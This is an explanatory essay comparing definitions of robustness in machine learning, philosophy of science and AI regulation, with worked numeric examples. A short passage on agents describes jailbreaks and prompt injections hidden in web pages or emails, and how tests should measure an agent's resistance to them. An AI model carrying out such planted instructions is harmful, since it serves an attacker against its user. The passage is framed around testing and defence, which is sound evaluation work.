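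These two scores can lead to different conclusions about whether a newer model is more robust. In an invented example, AlexNet is wrong on 44 per cent of clean images and, averaged over the five levels, on 80 per cent of images with added fog. A newer model is wrong on 24 and 60 per cent. Its corruption error is 60/80, or 0.75, which suggests progress. But fog raises both models' error rates by 36 percentage points, so the newer model's relative corruption error is 1, the same as AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich found a similar pattern in real models, with relative corruption robustness hardly changing between AlexNet and the later ResNet models.

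Engineers in industry use edited data too. Awadid and Robert, in *On Assessing ML Model Robustness*, describe a procedure from the French research programme Confiance.ai. Before testing, engineers set the largest deviation in the model's behaviour they will tolerate at a given strength of disturbance. They then disturb the test data, for example by blurring images to imitate a vibrating camera or removing pixels to imitate a faulty sensor, and compare the results with those on the original data. If the deviation is slightly too large, they may weaken the disturbance until the model passes. This shows where the model's domain ends, but the model has still failed the original requirement. The programme has also worked on formal proof, which Awadid and Robert say may not be feasible for some complex models.

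Edited photographs may be a poor guide to the changes a model will meet outside the laboratory. To find out, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 models under 213 conditions in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. Their natural shifts used only unedited images, including new test photographs collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure, pictures of familiar objects in a variety of scenes, and frames from videos. Robustness to edited images predicted robustness to these natural shifts weakly at best.

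People were about as accurate on the new photographs from the repeated ImageNet collection as on the originals, so the difficulty of the new photographs doesn't fully explain the models' lower accuracy on them. Only training on more diverse data made models more robust to several natural shifts, and it didn't always work.

### The worst of several distributions

An average over test conditions can hide a serious failure in one of them. Suppose model X is right for 96, 95 and 70 per cent of patients at three hospitals, and model Y for 86, 85 and 84 per cent. X has the better average, 87 against 85 per cent. But a patient at the third hospital is better off with Y. Researchers who want to protect the worst-served hospital choose θ to minimise

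max over Q in 𝒬 of [average loss under Q]

where 𝒬 is a set of distributions, in this case the patients of the three hospitals. This approach is called distributionally robust optimisation.

If a model's worst-case loss across the three hospitals is low, its loss on any mixture of their patients is also low, because a weighted average can't be worse than its worst part. For example, if the model is right for at least 84 per cent of patients at each hospital, it will be right for at least 84 per cent of any mixture, as long as the patients at each hospital stay the same. This doesn't necessarily hold for a fourth hospital with different equipment.

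The adversarial definition is a special case. If 𝒬 contains every distribution that can be produced by moving each input by at most ε, the worst distribution is the result of an attacker making the worst allowed change to every input. Both definitions require someone to choose the set. A set containing every conceivable distribution would be useless because, as Freiesleben and Grote point out, a model's performance always drops on some of them. A sensible set may also become unsuitable later, for example if people change their behaviour in response to the model's predictions.

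### Which of two models is more robust?

People who agree on the data can still disagree about which model is more robust. Suppose model A's accuracy falls from 95 per cent on ordinary data to 85 per cent on shifted data, while model B's falls from 70 to 69 per cent. B's accuracy changes less, but A is still more accurate on the shifted data.

*Machine Learning Robustness* (Ben Braiek and Khomh, 2024) lists several scores that researchers use for such comparisons. One is accuracy on shifted data divided by accuracy on clean data, which is 0.89 for A and 0.99 for B. B is more robust by that score, but a researcher who ranks models by accuracy on shifted data will prefer A.

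Taori and colleagues discussed a similar pair of models, one whose accuracy falls from 80 to 75 per cent on shifted data and another whose accuracy falls from 90 to 76. They wanted to call the first more robust, although the second is slightly more accurate after the shift. They objected to ranking models by accuracy on shifted data, since a model may do well there simply because it does well everywhere. They therefore asked whether a model does better on shifted data than expected from its ordinary accuracy.

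To work out what to expect, they took 78 standard models that nobody had designed to be robust, and plotted each model's accuracy on shifted data against its accuracy on ordinary data. After they rescaled both axes, the points lay close to a straight line. The line gives a baseline β(x), the shifted accuracy one would expect of a standard model whose ordinary accuracy is x. A model's effective robustness is

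ρ = (accuracy on shifted data) − β(accuracy on ordinary data).

(This ρ is unrelated to the ρ for adversarial loss.) A standard model scores about zero, and a positive score means the model does better than expected.

Whether A and B score well depends on the baseline. Suppose that a shift halves the odds of a right answer for standard models. A standard model with 95 per cent accuracy gives 19 right answers for each wrong one before the shift and 9.5 after it, so its accuracy falls to 90.5 per cent. By the same calculation, a standard model with 70 per cent accuracy falls to 53.8 per cent.

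| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on shifted data | 85% | 69% | A |
| Percentage points lost | 10 | 1 | B |
| Shifted accuracy divided by ordinary accuracy | 0.89 | 0.99 | B |
| Effective robustness, with the invented baseline | −5.5 points | +15.2 points | B |

Effective robustness compares a model with other models, so a model's score can change even if the model stays the same. If standard models did worse on the same test, with their odds cut to a quarter, A's baseline would be 82.6 per cent and its score would rise to +2.4 points.

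A method for making models robust can have positive effective robustness and still not be worth using, because it might reduce accuracy on both the original and the shifted data. Taori and colleagues therefore added a second measure, relative robustness, which is the model's accuracy on shifted data with the method minus its accuracy on the same data without it. The two measures gave opposite results for adversarially trained models in a test that used each model's worst frame in a short stretch of video. Effective robustness averaged +6.7 points, but relative robustness averaged −8.5 points. The adversarially trained models started with lower accuracy and lost less of it than expected, but on average they still made more errors on the video frames than the same models without adversarial training.

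Most current methods measure robustness through accuracy or a similar measure of task performance. *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* argues that this approach has no theoretical justification and proposes a measure based on an existing theory of model validation instead.

A hospital whose patients resemble the shifted data should choose A, which is right for 16 more patients in every hundred. B may be more interesting to a researcher who wants to know why the shift hardly affects some models. People choosing between models need both accuracy figures, because a single robustness score may not show that B is wrong almost a third of the time.

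### Is a consistently poor model robust?

B is at least right more than half the time. A classifier that labels every image "no pedestrian" performs no worse in fog than in clear air, because it never detects anyone in either. Researchers disagree about whether to call such a model robust.

*Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World*, a survey by Adhikarla, Zhang and colleagues (2023), describes robustness as "orthogonal to performance", so a model that does very poorly on both training and test data can still count as robust if its results are consistent. But the survey also says that robustness indicates a deeper understanding of the task and makes a model more trustworthy. These claims are hard to reconcile, since a classifier that never detects a pedestrian is consistent but has no understanding of the task.

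Freiesleben and Grote think it is meaningful to analyse a model's robustness only once the model generalises well enough, meaning that it makes few errors on new data from the same distribution as the training data. If it doesn't, they write, "robustness is the least of its problems". Ben Braiek and Khomh agree that good generalisation is necessary for robustness but not sufficient.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Freiesleben and Grote say the concept of robustness applies generally, and their definition only limits how far the target may move. The classifier that never detects a pedestrian stays within any such limit, so they could accept that it meets the definition and still consider testing it a waste of time.

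"Generalisation" also has more than one meaning. *Robustness and Generalization* (2010), a paper on learning theory, proves that a learning algorithm generalises if and only if it is "weakly robust". Both terms concern the gap between the average loss on training examples and the average loss on new ones. An algorithm that performs equally badly on both has no gap, so it generalises in this sense but not in Freiesleben and Grote's.

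Definitions of adversarial robustness also differ in whether they require correct answers. If robustness only requires that a small change to the input leave the answer the same, a classifier that always gives the same answer is perfectly robust. It does badly under Mądry and colleagues' definition, because a wrong answer produces a high loss whether or not an attacker caused it. *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (2023) gives a certified radius only for inputs that the smoothed classifier gets right. Writers can avoid the confusion by saying "stable but inaccurate" when they mean that.

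### Why swapping words is a poor test

Requiring the same answer causes a different problem with language, because a small change to a sentence can reverse its meaning. *The King is Naked* (La Malfa and Kwiatkowska, 2021) criticised researchers for applying the definition of adversarial robustness used for images to text.

Language models represent each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, which can be treated as a point in space. Under the definition borrowed from work on images, a model is robust if its answer stays the same for every point within a distance ε of the original words' embeddings. But almost none of those points correspond to a word, so a model might count as not robust because its answer changes at a point that no writer could produce.

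Researchers can avoid this by allowing only points that correspond to actual words, which means replacing some words with their neighbours. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska considered this inadequate too. A model that passes this test might treat "the movie was good" and "the film was nice" alike but still misread "an enjoyable thriller", which expresses a similar opinion in a different form. Words with opposite meanings also often have similar embeddings, because people use them in similar contexts, so a replacement can turn "good" into "bad", in which case the model should change its answer.

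La Malfa and Kwiatkowska proposed "semantic robustness" instead. A linguistic rule, such as negation, generates new sentences from an original one. The new sentences must still make sense for the task, so a rule for film reviews may not produce a recipe for risotto. If p is the model's performance on the original task and p′ its performance on the new sentences, the model is robust to the rule when

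average of p′ ≥ p − τ

where τ is the tolerance. The target is now performance, so the model's answer must change whenever the correct answer does.

They tested this idea on film reviews. Four types of small neural network got about 90 per cent of ordinary reviews right, but only 40 to 48 per cent of reviews that contained a simple negation. Guessing between the two possible answers would have been right about half the time. Extra training on negated sentences raised the accuracy of two types to about 60 and 64 per cent. Training for robustness in the borrowed sense didn't reliably help and sometimes did harm. On reviews that mixed praise with criticism, it reduced one type's accuracy from 47 to about 29 per cent.

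BERT, a larger language model already trained on a great deal of other text, was also about 90 per cent accurate on ordinary reviews, but it got 79 per cent of the negated ones right. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska suspected that this earlier training mattered more than the model's depth. All of these models are very small by today's standards, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

Semantic robustness still requires someone to decide what the correct answer is. One template in the study produces sentences such as "This horror movie is not very boring" and labels them as positive. Many readers would call that faint praise at best. If a model's output differs from the label, the model may have processed the negation incorrectly, or it may have classified the sentence as those readers would.

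### Language models and agents

Recent definitions have a similar structure. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) describes robustness as a trained model's capacity to keep predicting reliably under specified changes in its input. The model's performance must stay within an acceptable tolerance, whether the changes are deliberate attacks or ordinary events such as sensor noise.

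This works well enough for a model that sorts film reviews, but it leaves more to decide for a model that writes free text. It leaves even more to decide for an agent, a program in which a language model carries out tasks by using tools such as a search engine or a payment service. Developers of these systems have to consider rewording, repeated runs, tool failures and hostile inputs.

One way to test a model's robustness is to make the same request in different words. Suppose a tester asks 100 questions in ten wordings each, and the model answers 900 of the 1,000 prompts correctly. If all its mistakes are on the same ten questions, it gets the other 90 right in every wording. If it makes one mistake on each question, it gets none right in every wording. The average accuracy is 90 per cent in both cases, so the tester also needs to report how many questions the model answers correctly in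 every wording.

An agent may complete a task in one run and fail at it in the next, even when the request is identical, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. If it succeeds in 90 per cent of runs and the runs are independent, it will succeed eight times in a row only 43 per cent of the time. Since the conditions stay the same, this is arguably a matter of reliability rather than robustness, unless one counts the random choices as a disturbance.

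When a tool fails, the correct response may be unclear. Suppose an agent is buying a train ticket and the payment service stops responding. Trying again might mean paying twice, while giving up might leave the traveller without a ticket. A careful agent would check whether the first payment went through, and tell the traveller if it couldn't find out. A tester who counts only completed purchases would mark this as a failure. As in Koopman's tests of operating systems, a false report of success may be worse than an error message, because the traveller won't notice it until she is on the train.

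Hostile inputs include jailbreaks, which are requests designed to get around a model's restrictions, and prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a web page or email for an agent to read. A test of prompt injection needs to measure both how often the agent still completes the user's task and how often it carries out the attacker's instructions. An agent that refused every request would never carry out the attacker's instructions, but it would never complete the user's task either.

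Certificates for images don't carry over easily to attacks that hide instructions in text. An image certificate covers changes up to a certain distance, ε, but a hidden instruction can be a whole paragraph of ordinary English, and no obvious ε separates it from harmless text. Testers therefore rely mostly on attacks they already know, and an attacker who studies the defence may find a new one.

The available software also reflects the field's origins in image classification and similar tasks. Owotogbe and colleagues found 28 open-source tools for assessing robustness, released between 2016 and 2025. Most deal with deep neural networks and with inputs that an attacker has altered to cause an error, while support for language models is more limited. On 21 January 2026, only five had received changes to their main code in the previous 180 days. CleverHans, one of the best-known tools, was not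 among them. An inactive tool may still work, but a model that withstands all the attacks in it may not withstand attacks invented since the tool was last updated.

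## Can one definition cover all the technical uses?

Freiesleben and Grote propose a single definition for the many kinds of robustness that machine-learning researchers study. They define robustness as a relation between a target and a disturbance. The target is robust to the disturbance if no relevant change within a specified domain moves the target by more than a specified tolerance. They designed the definition for machine learning, but suggest in a footnote that it could be partly useful in other fields.

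A second footnote gives the definition as a formula. In slightly simplified notation, T is robust to M if

for all m in D: d(T, T | do(M = m)) ≤ α

T is the target, such as a model's accuracy. M is whatever varies, such as the scanner that takes an X-ray, and m is one of its possible values. The domain D is the set of values the claim covers. The expression do(M = m) means that someone sets M to m. The function d measures how far T then is from its baseline, and α is the tolerance, which can't be negative.

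### An X-ray model on three scanners

In an invented example, a model that detects pneumonia has an accuracy of 0.90 on X-rays from its developers' scanner. A hospital tests the model on its three scanners and will accept a change in accuracy of up to 0.05.

| Scanner | Accuracy | Distance from 0.90 | Within the tolerance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.88 | 0.02 | Yes |
| Second | 0.86 | 0.04 | Yes |
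| Third | 0.78 | 0.12 | No |

The model is robust over the first two scanners but not over all three. Because the condition must hold for every m in D, failure on one scanner makes the claim false, even if the hospital rarely uses that scanner. If the hospital raised its tolerance to 0.12, the model would be robust over all three.

The choice of d also matters. Suppose the hospital buys a sharper scanner, and the model's accuracy on it is 0.97. If d is the absolute difference between the two accuracies, the distance is 0.07 and the model no longer counts as robust, even though it has improved. The hospital can avoid this by counting only drops in accuracy. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska did this for film reviews, requiring only that performance not fall by more than τ.

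### Why the relation is causal

Freiesleben and Grote call robustness a causal concept because it concerns what would happen to the target if someone changed M. The change doesn't have to actually happen, so a model can be robust to a scanner that no hospital has bought yet.

The "do" in the formula also separates the effect of a change from the effects of whatever accompanies it. Suppose the third scanner is in the intensive care unit, where tubes and wires cover many patients' chests. The low accuracy might be due to the patients and not the scanner. Comparing X-rays already on file couldn't show which, but assigning patients to scanners at random could. If the patients are the cause, a new scanner won't help. A hospital that only wants to know how well the model works in intensive care can instead let M stand for the whole setting, in which case the X-rays on file are the right ones.

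Freiesleben and Grote consider the objection to this causal reading that a classifier is a mathematical function from pixels to labels, and a function's input doesn't cause its output any more than 3 causes its square, 9. They reply that people test functions running on physical machines, and that a causal description of a purely functional relation is at worst like "taking a sledgehammer to crack a nut". Causal language does add little for changes to single pixels, but for changes of scanner it affects how the hospital should run the test.

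### Does the word cover unrelated things?

Freiesleben and Grote think researchers use "robustness" so differently because they have different purposes. A maker of self-driving cars has to worry about attackers, while an epidemiologist who estimates the spread of a virus may not. Freiesleben and Grote reject the explanations that the word covers unrelated phenomena and that some other concept could replace it.

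Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2025), in *A.I. Robustness*, provide some evidence for the first of these. They systematically analyzed 560 papers, selected from about 100,000 search results in four databases, and concluded that the notion of robustness is "ill-defined". They report a general definition of robustness as the insensitivity of a model's performance to errors in its parameters, the numbers it has learned. But the two main branches they identify, robustness to attacks and to natural changes, mostly concern a model's inputs, so the general definition doesn't obviously cover either. An earlier version of the survey (Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues, 2022) adds that "performance" may mean accuracy, precision, running time or even robustness, depending on the paper.

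People can use a word inconsistently even if the things they apply it to have something in common. To show that the different kinds of robustness have something in common, Freiesleben and Grote describe them as versions of one relation.

| Kind of robustness | Target | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| To distribution shift | Accuracy in use | Lighting, cameras, patients |
| Adversarial | Accuracy in use | Inputs that an attacker alters |
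| Of predictions | The model's answer | A feature of the input, such as a test result |
| Of explanations | The explanation of an answer | The input, the model or the explanation method |

Explanations are the least familiar of these targets. A saliency map is meant to explain a classifier's answer by highlighting the pixels that seem to have mattered most. Researchers have found that a little noise in the image can change the map considerably, which makes it hard to trust. Others found that saliency maps can be robust to the specifics of the model. Freiesleben and Grote note that this result counts against the maps, since an explanation that stays the same when the model changes can't reveal much about the model.

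Freiesleben and Grote show that claims about different kinds of robustness share a form, so the kinds are not simply "unrelated phenomena". They don't show that the kinds have the same causes or remedies, but they don't need to, because they wanted a common language and they discuss separate remedies for each kind.

### Could another concept replace it?

Good generalisation, in their sense, can't show what a change in the environment would do, because the new data come from the same distribution as the training data. Some researchers speak of "out-of-distribution generalisation" when the new data come from a different distribution. Freiesleben and Grote object that this phrase doesn't specify which distributions count or how large a drop is acceptable, and that it applies only to performance. The first objection is easy to meet by adding a domain and a tolerance to the phrase. It would then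 mean much the same as robustness when the target is accuracy, but it still wouldn't cover explanations.

Extrapolation means making predictions beyond the range of the training data while the relation between inputs and right answers stays the same. A model trained on patients under 60 extrapolates when it assesses someone who is 80. Robustness also covers cases in which that relation changes. In 2020 a dry cough and a lost sense of smell were clear signs of COVID-19, but by the end of 2022 the virus had mutated and they were less common among infected people. For a model trained on 2020 data, these symptoms would still be within the training range, but their relation to infection would have changed. Freiesleben and Grote therefore regard extrapolation as at most one type of robustness problem.

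Uncertainty is the hardest of the three to separate from robustness. Researchers who quantify uncertainty also ask how the target varies with the conditions, but they weight each condition by how likely it is. Suppose the hospital sends 60 per cent of its patients to the first scanner, 39 per cent to the second and 1 per cent to the third. The model's expected accuracy is then

0.60 × 0.88 + 0.39 × 0.86 + 0.01 × 0.78 ≈ 0.87

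which is only 0.03 below the baseline. The expected result looks acceptable, yet the model still isn't robust over the three scanners. Freiesleben and Grote consider the two approaches complementary. An expected value can hide a rare disaster, but a robustness claim treats a condition that almost never occurs like one that occurs every day. The expected value also requires probabilities, and often nobody knows how likely a given change in the data is.

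### Do the engineering definitions fit?

Several older definitions fit the formula easily. When George Box compared statistical tests, the target was the false-alarm rate and M was the shape of the error distribution. In control engineering, the target is the loop's stability, M is the model error, and the tolerance is zero because the loop must stay stable for every error in the domain.

Taguchi's tiles fit Freiesleben and Grote's definition less well, because it treats robustness as yes-or-no and his average loss has no cut-off. Their formula can give a graded measure if we take the smallest tolerance at which a claim would hold. For the three scanners, that tolerance is 0.12. But this measure depends only on the worst condition, so it can rank two designs differently than an average would. The same difficulty arises with Koopman's failure rates for operating systems and with scores that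 average a classifier's errors over many kinds of image corruption.

Structural engineers judge damage in proportion to its cause, so they accept more damage from a large explosion than from a small one, but the formula has a single tolerance, α, for every m. An engineer could let the tolerance grow with the size of the explosion, or use the ratio of damage to cause as the target, but either change adds to Freiesleben and Grote's definition. Effective robustness, a score proposed by Taori and colleagues, fits even less easily because it compares a model with other models as well as with its own baseline.

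The definition therefore covers claims that something stays within a fixed limit, which are common in all these fields. It doesn't cover every score that people call a measure of robustness.

### A framework that allows averages

Tibo, Jaeger and Larsen (2021), in *A General Framework for Defining and Optimizing Robustness*, handle averages as well as worst cases, but only for classifiers. Their basic measure, in simplified notation, is

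r(x) = probability that f(x′) = f(x)

where f is the classifier, x is an input such as a photograph, and x′ is a randomly disturbed version of it. If 97 per cent of the disturbed versions of a photograph get the same label as the original, r(x) is 0.97.

A researcher then combines the values for many photographs into one score. She can average them, which suits ordinary disturbances such as noise. If she is worried about attackers, she can count only the photographs where r(x) is 1, because an attacker needs just one disturbed version that changes the label. She also chooses how to disturb the photographs and whether common ones should count for more than rare ones.

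The basic measure of robustness does not depend on whether the answers are correct. Tibo and colleagues postulate that robustness is separate from accuracy, and they accept that a classifier that gives the same answer for every input is maximally robust. *An Epistemic Approach to the Formal Specification of Statistical Machine Learning* (2020) includes correctness by treating robustness as recall on disturbed inputs. For a pedestrian detector, that is the share of real pedestrians it still finds.

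Keeping the two properties apart has an advantage, because Tibo and colleagues can then prove how they are connected. Suppose a classifier is right about 90 per cent of ordinary photographs. A disturbance changes the correct answer for 1 per cent of them, for instance by hiding the pedestrian completely, and changes the classifier's answer for 3 per cent. The classifier can be wrong about a disturbed photograph only if it was wrong about the original, the correct answer changed, or its own answer changed. At worst these cases don't overlap, so it is wrong about 10 + 1 + 3 = 14 per cent and right about at least 86 per cent. In general,

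accuracy after the disturbance ≥ a − ε − δ

where a is the original accuracy, ε is the share of correct answers that change and δ is the share of the classifier's answers that change. Robustness in this sense preserves whatever accuracy a classifier already has, and it can't make up for a lack of it.

### A logic of clear cases

Logicians can express a similar idea without measuring distance. In *Robust Classification in ML*, Pichler and Tagliaferri (2026) call a classification robust at a point if it holds throughout some neighbourhood of that point. Each point represents an input, such as an image of a handwritten digit. A clearly written 8 is surrounded by other images that the classifier labels as 8s, while a badly written 8 may have neighbours that it labels as 3s.

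The logic can also express what follows from a robust classification. In one of their examples, a classifier labels five images as 8s, of which three have two clearly closed circles and two are untidy. The untidy images make "every 8 has two clear circles" false. If only the three clear images count as robust, "every robust 8 has two clear circles" is true. Such a statement is true only if there is at least one robust case. None of the example's 7s is robust, so nothing follows robustly from the label "7", not even that the image contains a straight line.

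In this example, a person chose the three robust images beforehand. For the same reason, the person might require a classifier to be robust on clear stop signs but accept mistakes on parking signs. The logic helps work out what such choices imply, but someone still has to check that the classifier's answers stay the same around the chosen images. Pichler and Tagliaferri do not yet have a measure of how robust a classification is, but they plan to add one.

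### When several models agree

Scientists use "robustness analysis" for a practice with a different purpose. Every model of an ecosystem contains false simplifications, so in the 1960s the population biologist Richard Levins suggested studying the same question with several models that simplify in different ways but share a biological assumption. "Our truth", he wrote, "is the intersection of independent lies." If the models all lead to a similar result, that result probably doesn't depend on the details of any one of them.

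The philosopher William Wimsatt extended this idea to measurements, experiments and the senses in a 1981 essay, reprinted in *Characterizing the Robustness of Science* (Soler, Trizio and colleagues, 2012). He used probability to explain why agreement matters. If each step of an argument has a probability p of being wrong, an argument of n steps is sound with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With 20 steps and a 1 per cent risk at each, that is about 82 per cent, so the argument has about an 18 per cent chance of failing. But if three such arguments independently lead to the same result, the chance that all three fail is 0.18³, or about 0.6 per cent.

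This calculation is valid only if the arguments are independent. If all three rest on one false assumption, they fail together. Wimsatt called it "illusory robustness" when people wrongly presume that agreeing sources are independent.

Michael Weisberg, another philosopher, added in 2006 that researchers should look for the structure that the agreeing models share. They can then state a "robust theorem", that the result will follow wherever this structure exists, other things being equal. One example is the Volterra principle, that a poison killing both predators and prey tends to raise the proportion of prey. Biologists first derived it from equations for whole populations, and in 2008 Weisberg and Kenneth Reisman obtained it again from computer simulations of individual animals.

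Scholars dispute how much such agreement proves. Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober pointed out in 1993 that competing models can't be logically independent, since if one is true the others are false. Models may also agree because they share assumptions, and not because of anything in the world. In the Volterra case, for example, the first simulation that didn't show the principle was replaced by a more sophisticated one that did, according to *Robustness analysis* (Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen, 2023). If modellers keep only the simulations that reproduce a result, agreement among those simulations is hardly new evidence for it.

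Defenders of the practice make a more modest claim. Jaakko Kuorikoski and colleagues argue that varying a doubtful assumption can show that a result doesn't depend on it, which justifies more confidence in the result if the model's main assumptions are reasonably realistic. Houkes and colleagues report a general consensus that robustness analysis alone doesn't show that a result is true of the world. They also point out that disagreement may lead researchers to an assumption they had overlooked.

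A scientist could write Levins's idea in Freiesleben and Grote's notation, with the result as T, the choice of model as M, and a set of models as D. The formula would hold if the models agreed. But it doesn't require the models to be independent, and their agreement proves little if they aren't. The purpose also differs, since the hospital wants stable accuracy for its own sake, while Levins treated a result's stability as a reason to believe it. Freiesleben and Grote add that machine-learning developers usually test one model on varied data instead of comparing many models, and care about the model's structure mainly to the extent that it improves predictions.

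Léna Soler, who edited the 2012 volume with Wimsatt and others, prefers to keep "robustness" for agreement among partly independent methods and to use "solidity" for the broader idea of being reliable or well established. Her terms would prevent some confusion in the philosophy of science, but engineers and programmers are unlikely to give up a word they have used for decades.

### Does the definition exclude anything?

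Any system is robust under some choice of domain and tolerance. If the hospital puts only the first scanner in the domain, the X-ray model counts as robust. It also counts as robust with a tolerance of 1, because accuracy can't change by more than that. The same problem arises in Pichler and Tagliaferri's logic if each image can be its own neighbourhood, because every classification is then robust. They avoid this by using only the neighbourhoods that follow from the clear cases someone has picked.

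The definition therefore can't sort systems into robust and fragile ones by itself. It does rule out claims that leave out a part, and a claim that includes every part can be false, as it is for the three scanners. The definition also distinguishes robustness from resilience. If a model fails on a new scanner and recovers after its developers retrain it, it was not robust to the change, unless the target is its accuracy after retraining.

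In Freiesleben and Grote's account, the user chooses the domain by asking which changes might occur and what worst case people need a guarantee for. The tolerance also depends on the application. They would allow a smaller change in a model that supports doctors than in one that detects emails from fraudulent academic publishers. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a paper on the EU's AI Act, turns their account into the practical questions "robustness of what" and "robustness to what".

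Automated testing doesn't remove these choices. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) points out that even random disturbances come from a range that a person defined, and that this range only approximates what happens in the real world.

People also have different interests in how the domain and tolerance are chosen. A manufacturer that has already seen the results could leave the third scanner out of the domain and truthfully advertise a robust model, but that claim would not help patients whose X-rays come from that scanner. The manufacturer can make its claim more informative by fixing the domain and tolerance before the test and publishing them with the result, though how much loss is acceptable remains partly a value judgement.

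### The task and the people around the model

Before collecting data, developers decide what the model should predict, from which information, and how to measure success. A hospital might want to predict who has pneumonia, who will need oxygen, or whom a doctor would diagnose with pneumonia. Freiesleben and Grote recognise that these decisions can affect every later target, but leave them out because their influence is very difficult to evaluate and there is little or no research on it.

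The difficulty may come partly from the formula. When the hospital changes scanners, it can compare the model's accuracy before and after. If it switches from predicting pneumonia to predicting the need for oxygen, accuracy measures something different, so the difference between the two figures means little. The hospital would need a measure that makes sense for both tasks, such as the number of patients who recover. Unless someone tests the model on such a measure, it can pass every scanner test and still make predictions that don't help patients.

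At the end of their paper, Freiesleben and Grote remark that studying a model's performance may not be enough in fields such as medicine and criminal justice. Researchers may have to study the model as part of a sociotechnical system, in which the outcome depends on how well the model and the human decision-makers work together.

The formula allows this, since T can be the accuracy of the hospital's final diagnoses. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that radiologists know the third scanner's images are poor and check them with special care. The model's accuracy there is still 0.78, but the accuracy of the final diagnoses falls only from 0.95 to 0.93. With a tolerance of 0.05, the diagnoses are robust to the third scanner although the model isn't. On the second scanner, the model stays within its tolerance, but if the radiologists trust it so much that they stop looking closely, the accuracy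 of the final diagnoses might fall to 0.87, which is outside the 0.05 tolerance.

A test of the model alone would miss both effects. Freiesleben and Grote mention that a hospital may need additional evidence, such as prospective studies that follow clinicians while they work with a model.

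## How do AI guidelines, standards and laws define robustness?

People who write rules for AI usually want one text to cover many kinds of system, such as medical models, recruitment software and chatbots, so they tend to ask for robustness in general terms and leave others to specify the domain and the tolerance. Many also use the word more broadly than engineers do, because they mainly want to protect the people AI systems affect.

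### Two versions of the European guidelines

In 2018 the European Commission set up a group of 52 experts to write ethics guidelines for AI. The experts published a draft that December, received more than 500 comments on it, and published the final version on 8 April 2019.

The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) says that trustworthy AI should have an "ethical purpose", which includes complying with the law. It says that AI should also be "technically robust and reliable", because a "lack of technological mastery" can cause unintentional harm even when intentions are good.

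In the final version, trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust "both from a technical and social perspective". The experts also changed their explanation, which no longer blamed a lack of technical skill and now stated that even with good intentions "AI systems can cause unintentional harm". The two changes go together, because a system that works exactly as its developers intended can still do harm. For example, a model that correctly predicts which patients will miss an appointment may lead a clinic to double-book the people who find it hardest to get there. Some of the 500 comments may have prompted the new wording.

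Pratesi and Straccia's handbook entry, *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI by High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence*, repeats the experts' short explanation of robustness from a technical and a social perspective. The technical perspective means ensuring that a system is technically robust "as appropriate in a given context", such as its field of application. The social perspective means "due consideration of the context and environment in which the system operates".

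This doesn't explain much, because the experts explained the technical perspective as "technical robustness", mentioned context under both perspectives, and didn't say what should stay stable from a social perspective. The "context and environment" might be a source of disturbances, such as users who misunderstand the system. It might also include the staff who correct the system's mistakes. The experts probably didn't mean that fairness should stay stable, since they made ethical AI a separate component, although they called ethical and robust AI "closely intertwined". They began the passage by asking that people be confident that AI systems will not cause unintentional harm, so "robust from a social perspective" may mean little more than "harmless to society".

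One of the guidelines' seven requirements is "technical robustness and safety", which covers resistance to attack, a fallback plan, accuracy, reliability and reproducibility. None of the seven refers to "social robustness". In the draft, robustness and safety were separate items on a list of ten, and neither had "technical" in its name. In the final version, the experts added "social" to their general description of robust AI and "technical" to the requirement that developers have to meet. The checklist they completed in July 2020 is organised around the seven requirements, so it has a heading for technical robustness but none for social robustness.

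Other headings, such as human oversight and societal well-being, cover some of what a social perspective might include. In the draft, a fallback plan could mean switching from a statistical method to fixed rules or asking a human operator before continuing, so the technical requirement also involves people.

The Commission worded the idea differently again in its web summary, *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), which states that AI should be robust "both from a technical perspective while taking into account its social environment". Despite the word "both", the phrase names only one perspective, the technical one. On this wording, engineers would assess robustness technically while keeping the social environment in mind.

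### Definitions from the OECD, ISO and NIST

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted AI principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. The current wording on robustness is in *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)*. ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, define robustness in ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, a technical report on neural networks. *Lost in Vagueness*, by Roberta Tamponi and colleagues, discusses that definition. NIST's guidance on managing AI risks has its own definition, which is partly borrowed from another ISO document.

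| Source | What should stay stable | Under which conditions | How much may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Appropriate functioning, without unreasonable safety or security risks | Normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, and other adverse conditions | Risks must not become unreasonable |
| ISO/IEC | The level of performance | "Any circumstances" | No figure |
| NIST | The level of performance, with as little harm to people as possible | A variety of circumstances, including unexpected settings | No figure |

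Taken literally, the words "any circumstances" in the ISO/IEC definition put every possible condition in the domain, and the definition allows no loss of performance. No AI system could satisfy it, if only because computers stop working without electricity. The methods in the same technical report are less demanding. As Tamponi and colleagues describe them, statistical methods check whether performance drops only by a limited amount compared with undisturbed data, formal methods provide proofs under restrictive assumptions, and empirical methods rely on experiments and expert judgement. Anyone who uses these methods has to choose particular disturbances.

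NIST avoids the problem by writing "a variety of circumstances", though this is so loose that two or three might be enough. It also adds a demand that the ISO/IEC definition lacks. Besides performing as usual under expected uses, a robust system should minimise potential harm to people in an unexpected setting. Suppose a delivery robot designed for pavements ends up on a level crossing. If it continues its delivery at normal speed, its behaviour is stable, but it may get in the way of a train. NIST would want it to leave the tracks.

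This can still be a claim about stability if the target is the risk of harm instead of the robot's usual performance. The tester then needs to decide which harms count and how much risk is too much. NIST leaves those decisions to the organisations that use its guidance.

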